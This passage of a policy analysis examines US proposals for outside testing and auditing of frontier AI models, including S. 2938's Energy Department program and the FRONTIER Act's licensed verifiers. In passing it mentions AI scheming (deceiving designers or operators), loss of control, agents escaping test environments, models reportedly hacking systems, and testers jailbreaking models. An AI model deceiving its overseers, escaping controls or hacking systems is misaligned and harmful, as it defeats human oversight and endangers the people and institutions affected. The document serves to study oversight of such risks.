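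A developer could also bind itself by promising in its SB 53 framework to have an IVO assess each new model, though the developer would still decide how much the IVO could see.

### Should approval come before a mandate?

The Assembly committee based its case for approving auditors before requiring audits on the record of earlier California bills. Legislators had removed audit requirements from SB 53, from a bill on companion chatbots and from one on AI in health care. Newsom had vetoed another chatbot bill, one version of which had required audits. Industry groups had told the Legislature that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no accepted procedures or rules of conduct. The committee concluded that the lack of such a framework was the main obstacle to requiring audits, so the state should build one.

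This explanation is only partly convincing. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups made that complaint in a letter opposing AB 1405, the bill that would begin to set the rules of conduct. The Business Software Alliance also opposed the bill, arguing that a general framework for auditors "risks predetermining" the answer before legislators had identified the problem. Some of these groups would probably oppose a mandate even if the auditors were well qualified, but a working registry would remove one of their better arguments.

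The final laws set out in detail who may audit, but they don't resolve the harder part of the complaint, because the state no longer has to write the standards that an auditor would apply. Legislators dropped that requirement along with the commission.

It is also unclear who would pay to become an approved auditor when no developer has to hire one. Oakland Privacy, which supported AB 1405, said that new markets attract people to fill them but that the state can help the process along. That help is more useful once auditors have customers, and Illinois's audit mandate may provide some. An auditor could use a California designation as evidence of the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires. But the designation would probably come too late for the first round of audits, because California's criteria for IVOs are due on January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois requirement begins.

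Legislators could also require audits while they set up a system for approving auditors. Anthropic, which supported AB 1405 as a simple but important step, proposed in June that evaluations become mandatory within six months of a law's passage while the government develops standards and explores licensing. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would likewise both license IVOs and require their use. In a 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, noted that audits were already taking place while standards were still being written, and recommended that auditors disclose their methods in the meantime. Some early audits may be poor under this approach, but auditors who rarely get inside a frontier developer while legislators wait have little chance to learn which methods work there.

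Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797, enacted in 2026, directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation that would put an existing or new agency in charge of it. The law itself does not license auditors or give them access to developers. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended.

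## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: compulsory testing by the Department of Energy

The state bills rely on private auditors, whom the developer usually chooses and pays. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that the government do the testing instead. Their bill, S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would require frontier developers to join a Department of Energy testing program and give the department almost anything it needs for the tests, including model weights. They introduced it on September 29, 2025, and it hasn't left committee.

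### Systems, developers and risks covered

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It has no revenue or cost test, so a small company that crossed the threshold would have the same duties as the largest. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, lowering the threshold to cover them could therefore be slow.

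A covered developer is any person that "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps to start training one. A company that downloads an open model and substantially modifies it would have to take part. The definition, read literally, also covers an individual engineer who writes the code, though the sponsors are very unlikely to have intended that.

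The program would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, scheming (a system deceiving its designers or operators), threats to critical infrastructure, and a foreign adversary or terrorist group turning a system into a weapon. Unlike most definitions of catastrophic risk, the bill's definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The definition of loss of control is especially loose, since it includes any case where a system behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that replied in English after a company had set it to use French would qualify. These broad definitions do less harm than they would if the bill punished developers for incidents, but they give the testers little help in deciding what to look for first.

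The list also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model can break into a computer network, but not whether it will erode the labor market, because that depends on how employers use it after release.

### The program from enactment to expiry

The bill sets this timetable:

- On enactment: Developers' duties, the bar on deployment and the penalties begin, because the bill gives no later date for them.
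- Within 90 days: The Secretary establishes the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program.
- Within 360 days: The Secretary sends Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight.
- At least once a year after that: The Secretary updates the recommendation with new results.
- After seven years: The program ends, unless Congress renews it.

For up to 90 days, developers would be required to take part in a program that didn't yet exist. The expiry clause has a similar flaw, because it ends the program without repealing that requirement.

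The department would have to offer "standardized and classified" testing. Its testers would try to jailbreak each system, or get around its safeguards, using techniques at least as good as those they expect from real attackers. Where feasible, the department would arrange "blind" evaluations, a term the bill leaves undefined, and classified assessments by independent third parties. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks found and on safety measures. The department would also use the results to recommend ways to contain dangerous systems.

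All of this is government evaluation. The bill never mentions frontier AI frameworks, so it would not require anyone to check whether a developer keeps its published promises or whether those promises are good enough. Others could still use the results to help make those judgments, if they were allowed to see them.

The recommendation to Congress would have to go well beyond testing and propose standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. The program would also have to develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that could match or exceed people in most domains and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. The bill lists "potential nationalization" as one option. The first recommendation might rest on little evidence, because the department could have been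 testing for as little as 270 days.

### What a developer would have to hand over

On request, a developer would have to give the Secretary the "materials and information necessary to carry out the program". The bill gives these examples:

- the system's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights;
- its "interface engine" or other implementation;
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

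"Interface engine" is probably a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model. Since these are only examples, the department could also ask for internal test records and logs. The bill doesn't mention interviews with staff.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill offers deeper access than any state bill. Government scientists could get a model's training data as well as its weights, which would let them check whether the data included their test questions and how much dangerous biology it contained.

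The word "necessary" is the only limit on requests, and the program's purposes are so broad that a developer would struggle to show that a request was unnecessary. The bill doesn't provide a way to settle such disputes.

Under the bill's text, a developer has to hand over materials only when the department asks for them. Supporters have described the duty as stronger than that. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Sen. Hawley's office, describes developers submitting product information before they deploy new technology. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favorable analysis from MIRI, describes them disclosing essentially everything about a system before deployment. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI.)

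The same analysis criticizes the bill for not requiring disclosure before training starts or before a company uses a model internally. The gap is somewhat smaller than the analysis suggests, because the duty to answer requests isn't tied to deployment. The department could ask about a model that only the developer's staff were using, but it would first have to know that the model existed, and the bill doesn't require anyone to report that.

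The gap became more important in 2026. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups complained that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They asked for models to be examined before internal deployment as well as before public release. Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the testing organization Apollo Research, recommended to a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that Congress require evaluations during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

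### Is it a license?

S. 2938 would bar a developer from deploying a covered system unless the developer was taking part in the program and had supplied what the department requested. "Deploy" means providing access to the system outside the developer's custody, including by publishing it as open source. Unlike Illinois, the bill doesn't exempt access given mainly for evaluation, so a developer might have to comply with the federal program before letting a private evaluator try a new model.

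A violation would cost at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, so a developer that withheld its weights for a year would owe at least $365 million. In Illinois, a developer that misses its first audit faces a maximum fine of $1 million, probably for the whole year. The federal bill doesn't specify whether the fine is civil or criminal, or who would impose it.

Under S. 2938, a developer could release a model whatever the department's tests showed, as long as the developer had taken part in the testing and handed over what the department wanted. If the tests showed that a model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the department would report this and recommend precautions, but could not block the release. Under a license, by contrast, an agency decides whether a product meets a standard and can refuse permission if it doesn't. The bill has no safety standard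 and no decision to approve or refuse, so news reports weren't quite right to treat it as a system of government approval. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), for example, describes the fine as applying for each day a system operates "without government clearance".

In practice the difference could be smaller. The bill doesn't define "participate", set a deadline for finishing the tests or specify whether they must be finished before release. If participating means completing the tests, the department could hold up a release for months by working slowly or repeatedly asking for more materials. A developer that thought a request was unlawful would have to challenge it in court under general administrative law, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if it refused the request and lost. Most companies would probably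 wait. Adding a few lines to the bill, such as a 60-day limit on testing, would remove much of the department's power to delay releases.

Coyle (2025), in *Review*, a post on a chemical security blog, called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to turn into active regulation. The description "regulatory scheme" is fair, since a duty to disclose, backed by large fines, is regulation in the ordinary sense. The bill requires developers to give the government information about a model but lets them decide how safe the model should be.

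The prediction is less certain. Coyle points out that nothing in the bill prohibits the department from regulating, but a federal agency needs authority from Congress to regulate, and a bill doesn't grant that authority just by not prohibiting regulation. The only rule the bill lets the Secretary propose is a new definition of covered systems, which Congress would have to approve. The sponsors do seem to expect more regulation, because they ask for a plan that includes licensing, but Congress would have to pass a second law to put the plan into effect.

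### Secrecy, contractors and money

The bill has very little about protecting the code, data and weights that developers would give the government, which are their most valuable property. The tests and third-party assessments would be classified, which limits who may see the results. But the bill has no rules on trade secrets, on how the department must store weights, or on when it must return or destroy its copies. It also doesn't stop the department from passing submitted materials to other agencies for other purposes, which might reasonably worry a company in a copyright dispute over its training data.

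Illinois lets developers insist on security protocols such as on-site review. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could agree to inspect weights at the developer's offices but wouldn't have to.

Coyle warned that the department could share what it received on its own initiative or release it under the Freedom of Information Act. The risk of release under the act is small, because the act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and properly classified information, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. Theft is a greater concern, because foreign intelligence services would have a strong reason to attack the department if it held copies of every leading American model. The bill relies on existing federal security rules to keep them out.

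The bill also has no criteria for choosing third-party assessors, no ban on conflicts of interest and no rule on who pays them. These gaps could affect the government's own tests too, because contractors run most of the department's national laboratories. The bill would not prevent an expert who consults for one AI company from examining a competitor's model weights.

The bill doesn't require the department to publish anything, although Blumenthal said in the press release that the program would provide the public with information. Developers would get reports on their own systems, and Congress would get the yearly recommendations, parts of which might have to be classified, so a hospital choosing between two models might never learn that one of them had done badly in the tests.

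The bill also provides no new funding, as Coyle noted. The department would have to pay for the program from its existing budget or ask Congress for more. CAISI does its voluntary testing on a small budget, and testing under S. 2938 would be more demanding because it would have to cover every participating system and an almost unlimited range of risks.

### From a licensing proposal to a testing bill

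Before introducing this bill, Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a licensing system. Under the framework for AI legislation they published in September 2023, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have needed programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. The oversight body would have had the authority to audit companies that applied.

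The 2025 bill keeps the testing but only requires the department to study licensing. It also drops incident reporting, so a developer wouldn't have to tell the department if a model caused serious trouble after release. The purposes section partly explains the change, stating that the program is supposed to give Congress "empirical data" before it makes regulatory decisions. Collecting data first is sensible if the data arrive soon enough. It also made the bill easier to present to Republicans as fact-gathering.

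Between the two proposals, on December 19, 2024, senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a narrower bill with a stronger power over releases. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a new under secretary whom the president would nominate (MeriTalk, *Senate bill seeks to create AI safety review office in Commerce*).

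The office would have tested frontier models for extreme risks before deployment, according to MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. Sen. Hassan's office explains in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* that the sponsors limited those risks to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The bill would also have required developers to follow cybersecurity and red-teaming standards and prohibited the deployment of risky models, according to the summary in *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills.

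The prohibition makes the 2024 bill much closer to a licensing system than S. 2938 is. A bad test result could have kept a model off the market, whereas under S. 2938 it would only lead to a report. The 2024 bill's narrower list of risks would also have suited a government tester better, since federal scientists know much more about weapons than about subjects such as fair competition. But the senators introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed without a vote.

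### Senator Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, adopted the proposed Energy Department program in her own AI legislation. A December 2025 summary from her office included an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program" in that department. In March 2026 she released a nearly 300-page discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Title VI would set up the program under the same name.

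The threshold and the duty to take part are also the same. Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act bill sets direction for future US AI regulation* (2026) reports that systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join the program, with further mandatory disclosures. The draft would also make CAISI permanent, according to an endorsement in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from Sen. Blackburn's office. The federal government would then have two bodies with overlapping work, one for compulsory evaluation and one mainly for standards.

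Blackburn's draft weakened the program's prospects by combining it with measures on children's safety, copyright, political bias, data centers and the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects to several of these measures and to the proposal, also in S. 2938, that the Energy Department study nationalization. The law firm Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes the draft as unlikely to advance in its current form, but suggests that the provisions on evaluating advanced systems might reappear in narrower bills.

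### Should the government do the testing?

The best argument for government testers is their access to classified weapons knowledge. The Energy Department's laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons, and their staff are used to classified work. Government testers also don't depend on developers for fees. CAISI needs a developer's consent to test a model, but testers under S. 2938 would not.

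Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for AI legislation in October 2026 that provide for testing by both government and third parties. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said that testing for risks such as nuclear and biological weapons might need national security expertise, while a third-party tester might have the expertise to test for AI agents that deceive their operators or escape from test environments. S. 2938 leaves some room for this division of work by including third-party assessments, but it would classify them and require them only where feasible. The FRONTIER Act would give private verifiers a larger role.

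Secrecy is a drawback in tests unrelated to weapons, because outside researchers can't correct a flawed test that they aren't allowed to see. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the act would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, instead of leaving it "buried inside the national security apparatus". Much the same criticism would apply to a classified program at the Energy Department, even though the department has many civilian functions.

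Government testers can also come under political pressure. In an August 2026 letter (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026), Democratic senators complained that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" could make American models look less dependable than Chinese ones. They were responding to the Trump administration's treatment of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they asked for clear public rules in a statute. S. 2938 would put testing into statute without making the rules clear, because developers could still be unsure what the classified tests measured, how long they would take and how the government would react to the results.

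On balance, the case for compulsory government testing is strong for weapons and perhaps for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It is weaker for loss of control, where private researchers have relevant experience and can learn from one another's published work. Testing of any kind is probably the wrong way to assess risks to labor markets and competition.

### Why the bill has not moved

Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the bill from the start. Its president, Brad Carson, told FedScoop (*Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*) that the bill was a serious attempt at transparency and accountability. Hawley argued that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported", and Blumenthal argued that companies had rushed unsafe products to market without basic testing.

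The sponsors' case became more urgent in 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked government websites and other companies' systems. In September the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing in a letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Hawley was milder in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), saying he was glad the administration was already doing some of this testing informally but wanted "a little more process around it".

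The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since Hawley introduced it. The committee's chair, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, decides which bills it takes up. In the autumn of 2025, Cruz strongly supported the Trump administration's plan to remove "red tape and onerous regulation" from AI, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). A year later, he was more open to safety legislation but was working on a different bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. He also spoke of a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, which seems different from a testing program inside a government department.

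On September 30, Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents in the Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs, and Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938 there. The hearing could not bring the bill closer to a vote, because the bill is before a different committee, Commerce. By then Hawley also had a second proposal to promote, which would make developers liable for recklessly designed agents.

Most Republicans at the hearing stressed competition with China. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa warned against falling behind. This objection has some force against S. 2938 because the tests have no time limit and could delay a model's release. The bar on deployment would legally apply to Chinese developers who offer models in the United States, but the department would have trouble fining a company with no American office, so the delays would mainly affect American companies. The objection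 is weaker against the testing itself, since the bill wouldn't let the department reject a model.

President Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax" in September, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could police themselves. Thune partly disagreed, saying of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). But the talks on his own bill stalled too, and Cruz said that any committee vote on it would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Congress was also short of time. When the Associated Press canvassed members in September, Scott listed unfinished business such as the budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch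 bill on Wednesday*).

S. 2938 will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. In October Roll Call noted that Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee if Democrats took the Senate in the midterms. Cantwell wants compulsory testing, but with standards from NIST, and has co-sponsored a bill to write CAISI into law. If Cantwell became chair, the sponsors might get their testing program through the committee more easily by moving it out of the Energy Department.

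## The FRONTIER Act: audits for large developers and licensed verifiers for the largest

The FRONTIER Act would require large AI developers to give two kinds of private reviewers access. Large frontier developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks, much as Illinois will require. The very largest would also have to retain a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether those frameworks and the safeguards behind them are good enough, an outside judgment that no state requires.

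Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and the House referred it to two committees. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which they had released seven weeks earlier.

### Who counts as large or very large

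Under the bill, a frontier developer is any company that trains, or starts to train, a model above the usual computing threshold. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Whether it must also give outsiders access depends on money, which the bill counts over the previous 36 months and across the company's affiliates.

| | Revenue | AI development spending | Outside review |
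|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Compliance audit every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus an IVO assessment at least every six months |

A company has to meet both conditions to reach a tier. The spending figure includes training, security and evaluation, however the company's accountants treat them. Parshall (2026), in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, estimates that the top tier would contain roughly five companies. (Daniel Parshall founded the Canary Institute for AI Policy.)

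Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor of the bill, argued in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) that tying the duties to AI spending would spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the tiers to grading an essay. A professor can quickly see whether a student answered the question but needs much longer to judge the argument. It therefore makes sense to reserve the expensive review for the companies that probably pose the most risk.

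Size is only a rough guide to risk, though. A developer with $4.9 billion in revenue over three years would get only a compliance audit, even if it had the most capable model in the country. King also points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything and still fall outside the top tier. It would also fail the $50 million revenue test for the lower tier, so it would owe no audit at all. King would count a developer as very large if it met either condition, which would put such a company in the top tier.

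The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the computing and money thresholds but not lower them. This is odd because the bill tells the Under Secretary to consider improvements in training efficiency. Those improvements let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold.

### The yearly compliance audit

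Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish a framework and retain an auditor. Section 4(c), the audit clause, has the same rules as Illinois on the auditor's competence, financial interests and pay. It also requires nearly the same contents in the audit report and sets the same 30-day deadline for publishing a redacted copy.

The main improvement is broader access for auditors. The federal clause covers "materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for the audit, while the Illinois right to "materials" doesn't clearly extend to interviews or computer systems. Under the federal clause, an auditor could question the engineer who tested a model for biological weapons risks and search the company's servers for the logs, instead of relying on copies the company selected.

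Auditors' right to interview staff would be more useful if the staff had legal protection. The June draft banned retaliation against whistleblowers, but the sponsors left that section out of the FRONTIER Act. An engineer who spoke frankly to an auditor would have to rely on state law or the employer's goodwill.

The bill doesn't make clear whether "systems" includes the AI models themselves. It doesn't define the word, and a later clause refers to a developer's "model, system, or operations" as if these were different things. In the section on state law, the drafters would stop states from requiring developers to provide access to "an AI model, model weights, training data, source code", but they named none of these in the auditor's right of access. An auditor who wanted to query a model could still cite the words "all other information", but would have to show that a check on compliance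 required it.

The federal audit would be narrower than the one in Illinois, which also covers the developer's redactions and public statements. The federal auditor would check whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework and would assess the internal controls meant to ensure compliance.

That might matter less if the frameworks were better. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for them, a power no Illinois official has. A rule could, for example, specify how much time and expertise a biological weapons test needs, and a developer that had planned less would then have to commit to more in its framework.

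The bill leaves some doubt about whether developers would have to follow these rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes frameworks as "conforming" to the minimum requirements, but section 4, which lists what a framework must contain, never mentions them. A court would probably require developers to follow the rules, since the rules would otherwise have no purpose. Penalties are less certain, because the fines in section 4 apply to violations of "this section" and the rules come from section 3.

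### Getting and losing an IVO license

The Under Secretary would have the same 180 days to write licensing rules for IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan that sets out:

- the benchmarks and methods it would use to judge a developer's safety measures;
- how it would recommend corrections and check that the developer made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date;
- its subcontractors and the technical qualifications of its staff.

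This resembles the 2025 version of California's SB 813, in which private bodies also proposed their own methods, except that the Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for every assessment. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of safety. No plan could meet a strict reading of that standard, because an IVO can only recommend safeguards and a developer is free to ignore them. The Under Secretary would presumably ask instead whether the plan could detect an unsafe model.

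The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license on finding that the IVO had:

- submitted a materially misleading plan, or seriously departed from its plan;
- lost its independence;
- fallen behind the technology with its methods;
- failed in its other duties under the bill;
- verified models that turned out not to be acceptably safe.

An IVO could defend itself against the last finding by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a strong reason to put their concerns in writing. It may also encourage them to recommend every precaution they can think of, to protect themselves if something goes wrong.

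### Would licensing keep verifiers strict?

A developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it. Section 4(c) bans results-based pay for auditors, but section 5, which covers IVOs, has no such ban and leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an essay on the June draft from the Institute for Law & AI, makes the best case for licensing. Bullock argues that auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees, as in Illinois, will compete to cause their customers the least trouble, and that an agency that can write detailed rules and revoke licenses could stop this. Bullock also thinks Illinois lacks the capacity to run such a system for technology companies based in other states.

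Supporters of IVOs also expect competition to help. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, covers the June draft and describes private organizations as more agile than a federal regulator and better able to use the same technology as the companies they assess. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to reach them. King expects IVOs to compete on quality because no developer would want one that was slow, incompetent or expensive.

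King's argument doesn't show that a lenient IVO would lose business. A developer has good reasons to prefer a fast and cheap IVO, but it may also prefer a lenient one. With about five customers in the country, an IVO that lost one could lose a fifth of its business. The threat of losing its license would have to be the main deterrent to leniency, and how serious that threat was would depend on the Under Secretary.

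The Under Secretary might not have the staff to check anyone's work. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the office in one line of its definitions section, with no funding and no special power to hire technical experts. The June draft assigned licensing to CAISI and authorized $100 million a year for it. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, so a Secretary who thought fears about AI were exaggerated could choose someone who agreed.

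Very large developers would have to retain an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that has room for a client. If nobody got a license, the requirement would never take effect. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* predicts that the market will take years to develop, although the bill would block state rules immediately. A single IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for all five or so companies, and any that couldn't find an IVO by the deadline would be breaking the law. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

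### What an IVO could see

An IVO may ask for the same things as a compliance auditor: materials, records, personnel, systems and other information reasonably necessary for its work. That wording covers more for an IVO, because an IVO has to assess in detail whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and it can hardly do that without trying to get around them. It would have a good argument for querying an unreleased model, and a fairly good one for testing a version with reduced safeguards, since it needs to know what the safeguards are preventing. The bill also applies to models that a company uses only internally. The Under Secretary could remove the remaining doubt by including direct testing in the minimum requirements for assessments.

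The case for a copy of the weights is weaker, because an IVO could do most of this testing at the developer's offices.

Developers would have less freedom to restrict an IVO than to restrict an auditor. For auditors, the bill repeats the Illinois clause on security protocols, which doesn't require the protocols to be reasonable. Limits on an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". A total ban on taking notes would probably fail that test, since the developer could protect its secrets by keeping the notes on its premises.

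The clause on IVOs gives developers oddly few reasons to restrict access. It omits cybersecurity, national security and public safety, all of which can justify restricting an auditor. A developer could still guard its weights, because they are almost certainly trade secrets. It would have more trouble justifying limits on test results that had no commercial value but could help someone make a weapon.

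An IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, which goes directly to the Under Secretary. The Attorney General could then seek a court order and a fine for each day of refusal. Illinois officials would see only a copy redacted by the developer.

### The six-month cycle

The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least every six months. The reports don't have to coincide with the release of a model, so a developer could release one in March and hear in June that its safeguards were inadequate. Each report would start a short exchange:

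1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
3. Within seven days of getting this reply, the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its own account of the findings, with the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

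The developer's account must include the IVO's view on whether the developer followed its framework, but the bill doesn't require the IVO to form one, because that is the compliance auditor's job. The requirement is probably left over from the June draft, in which IVOs also did the compliance audits.

If new information, new capabilities or changes to a model invalidated an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report, which would start a similar exchange with shorter deadlines. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an IVO's findings, to check whether a developer had made promised corrections or to follow up on a safety incident.

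An IVO's most urgent duty would be to refer a matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of determining that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Confidentiality terms couldn't prevent the referral, since the law would require it. Compliance auditors would have no such duty, so mandatory warnings would cover only the top tier, as Parshall notes. An auditor who found something alarming at a smaller developer might even be bound by contract to keep quiet.

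The FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to confirm that the model a developer releases is the one it assessed. In *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, Parshall pointed out the same gap in the June draft. A company could have one version assessed and release a later one, and the required reports might not reveal the switch. Parshall suggests registering a digital fingerprint of the assessed weights and having the auditor confirm that it matches the released model. This would cost very little, and the Under Secretary could probably require it by regulation.

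### The "acceptable levels" test

An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill's definition, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. In symbols, a simple version of the test is:

B > p × L

Here B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose a model has an expected benefit of $50 billion and the only catastrophe it could cause is a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. The safeguards are acceptable if the probability of that pandemic is below 0.5 percent. If the expected benefit doubles, the limit rises to 1 percent, so a more useful model can pass with a higher probability of catastrophe.

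An IVO would find these numbers very hard to estimate. No AI model has caused a pandemic, so there are no past cases to help determine whether the probability is 0.4 percent, which passes, or 0.6 percent, which fails. Tests can show that a model gives useful answers about a virus, but the probability also depends on how many people want to cause a pandemic and what other obstacles they face. The benefits are uncertain too, and the bill doesn't specify whose benefits count or over what period. A developer's profits might count, and so might a medicine that someone else discovers with the model ten years later.

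Much of the information on benefits would come from the developer, which has a reason to be optimistic about them. Parshall quotes a line that the AI model Fable produced while he was reviewing the June draft: "The auditor certifies a balancing test, and the developer holds the scale." He compares the system to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law under which company managers design financial controls and auditors attest to them. Adequacy reviews under that law can become box-checking, and Parshall argues that AI audits will too unless the standard sets a minimum.

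A more basic problem is that the test requires only that the benefits exceed the remaining risk. If a model's benefits were large enough, a developer could pass without a cheap safeguard that would have halved the risk. SB 1047's standard of reasonable care would probably have required that safeguard, because courts in negligence cases consider a precaution's cost and how much harm it would prevent. Under the federal test, a company could also count all the benefits of its model even if customers could get most of them from a safer one.

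Weighing costs and benefits can produce a strict result. Parshall cites work by the economist Chad Jones that would justify spending 1 to 5 percent of GDP each year on reducing catastrophic risk, far more than anyone spends now. But Jones asks how much protection is worth buying, which is a better question than the one in the bill.

King thinks the bill is right not to fix technical standards, because they would soon be out of date. That is a good reason to let IVOs choose their own tests, but a less convincing one for leaving the acceptable amount of risk so vague, since two IVOs could run identical tests on the same model and reach opposite conclusions by assuming different benefits. The Under Secretary could reduce the problem by publishing standard assumptions, or by setting a maximum probability for the worst outcomes regardless of the benefits, if the courts accepted such a limit as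 consistent with the definition.

### What happens if a developer fails

A developer that violated the framework, audit or reporting duties could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A top-tier developer could owe up to the same amount for failing to retain an IVO, denying it access, missing a deadline in the exchange of reports or misrepresenting the findings. The Attorney General could sue, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to the system.

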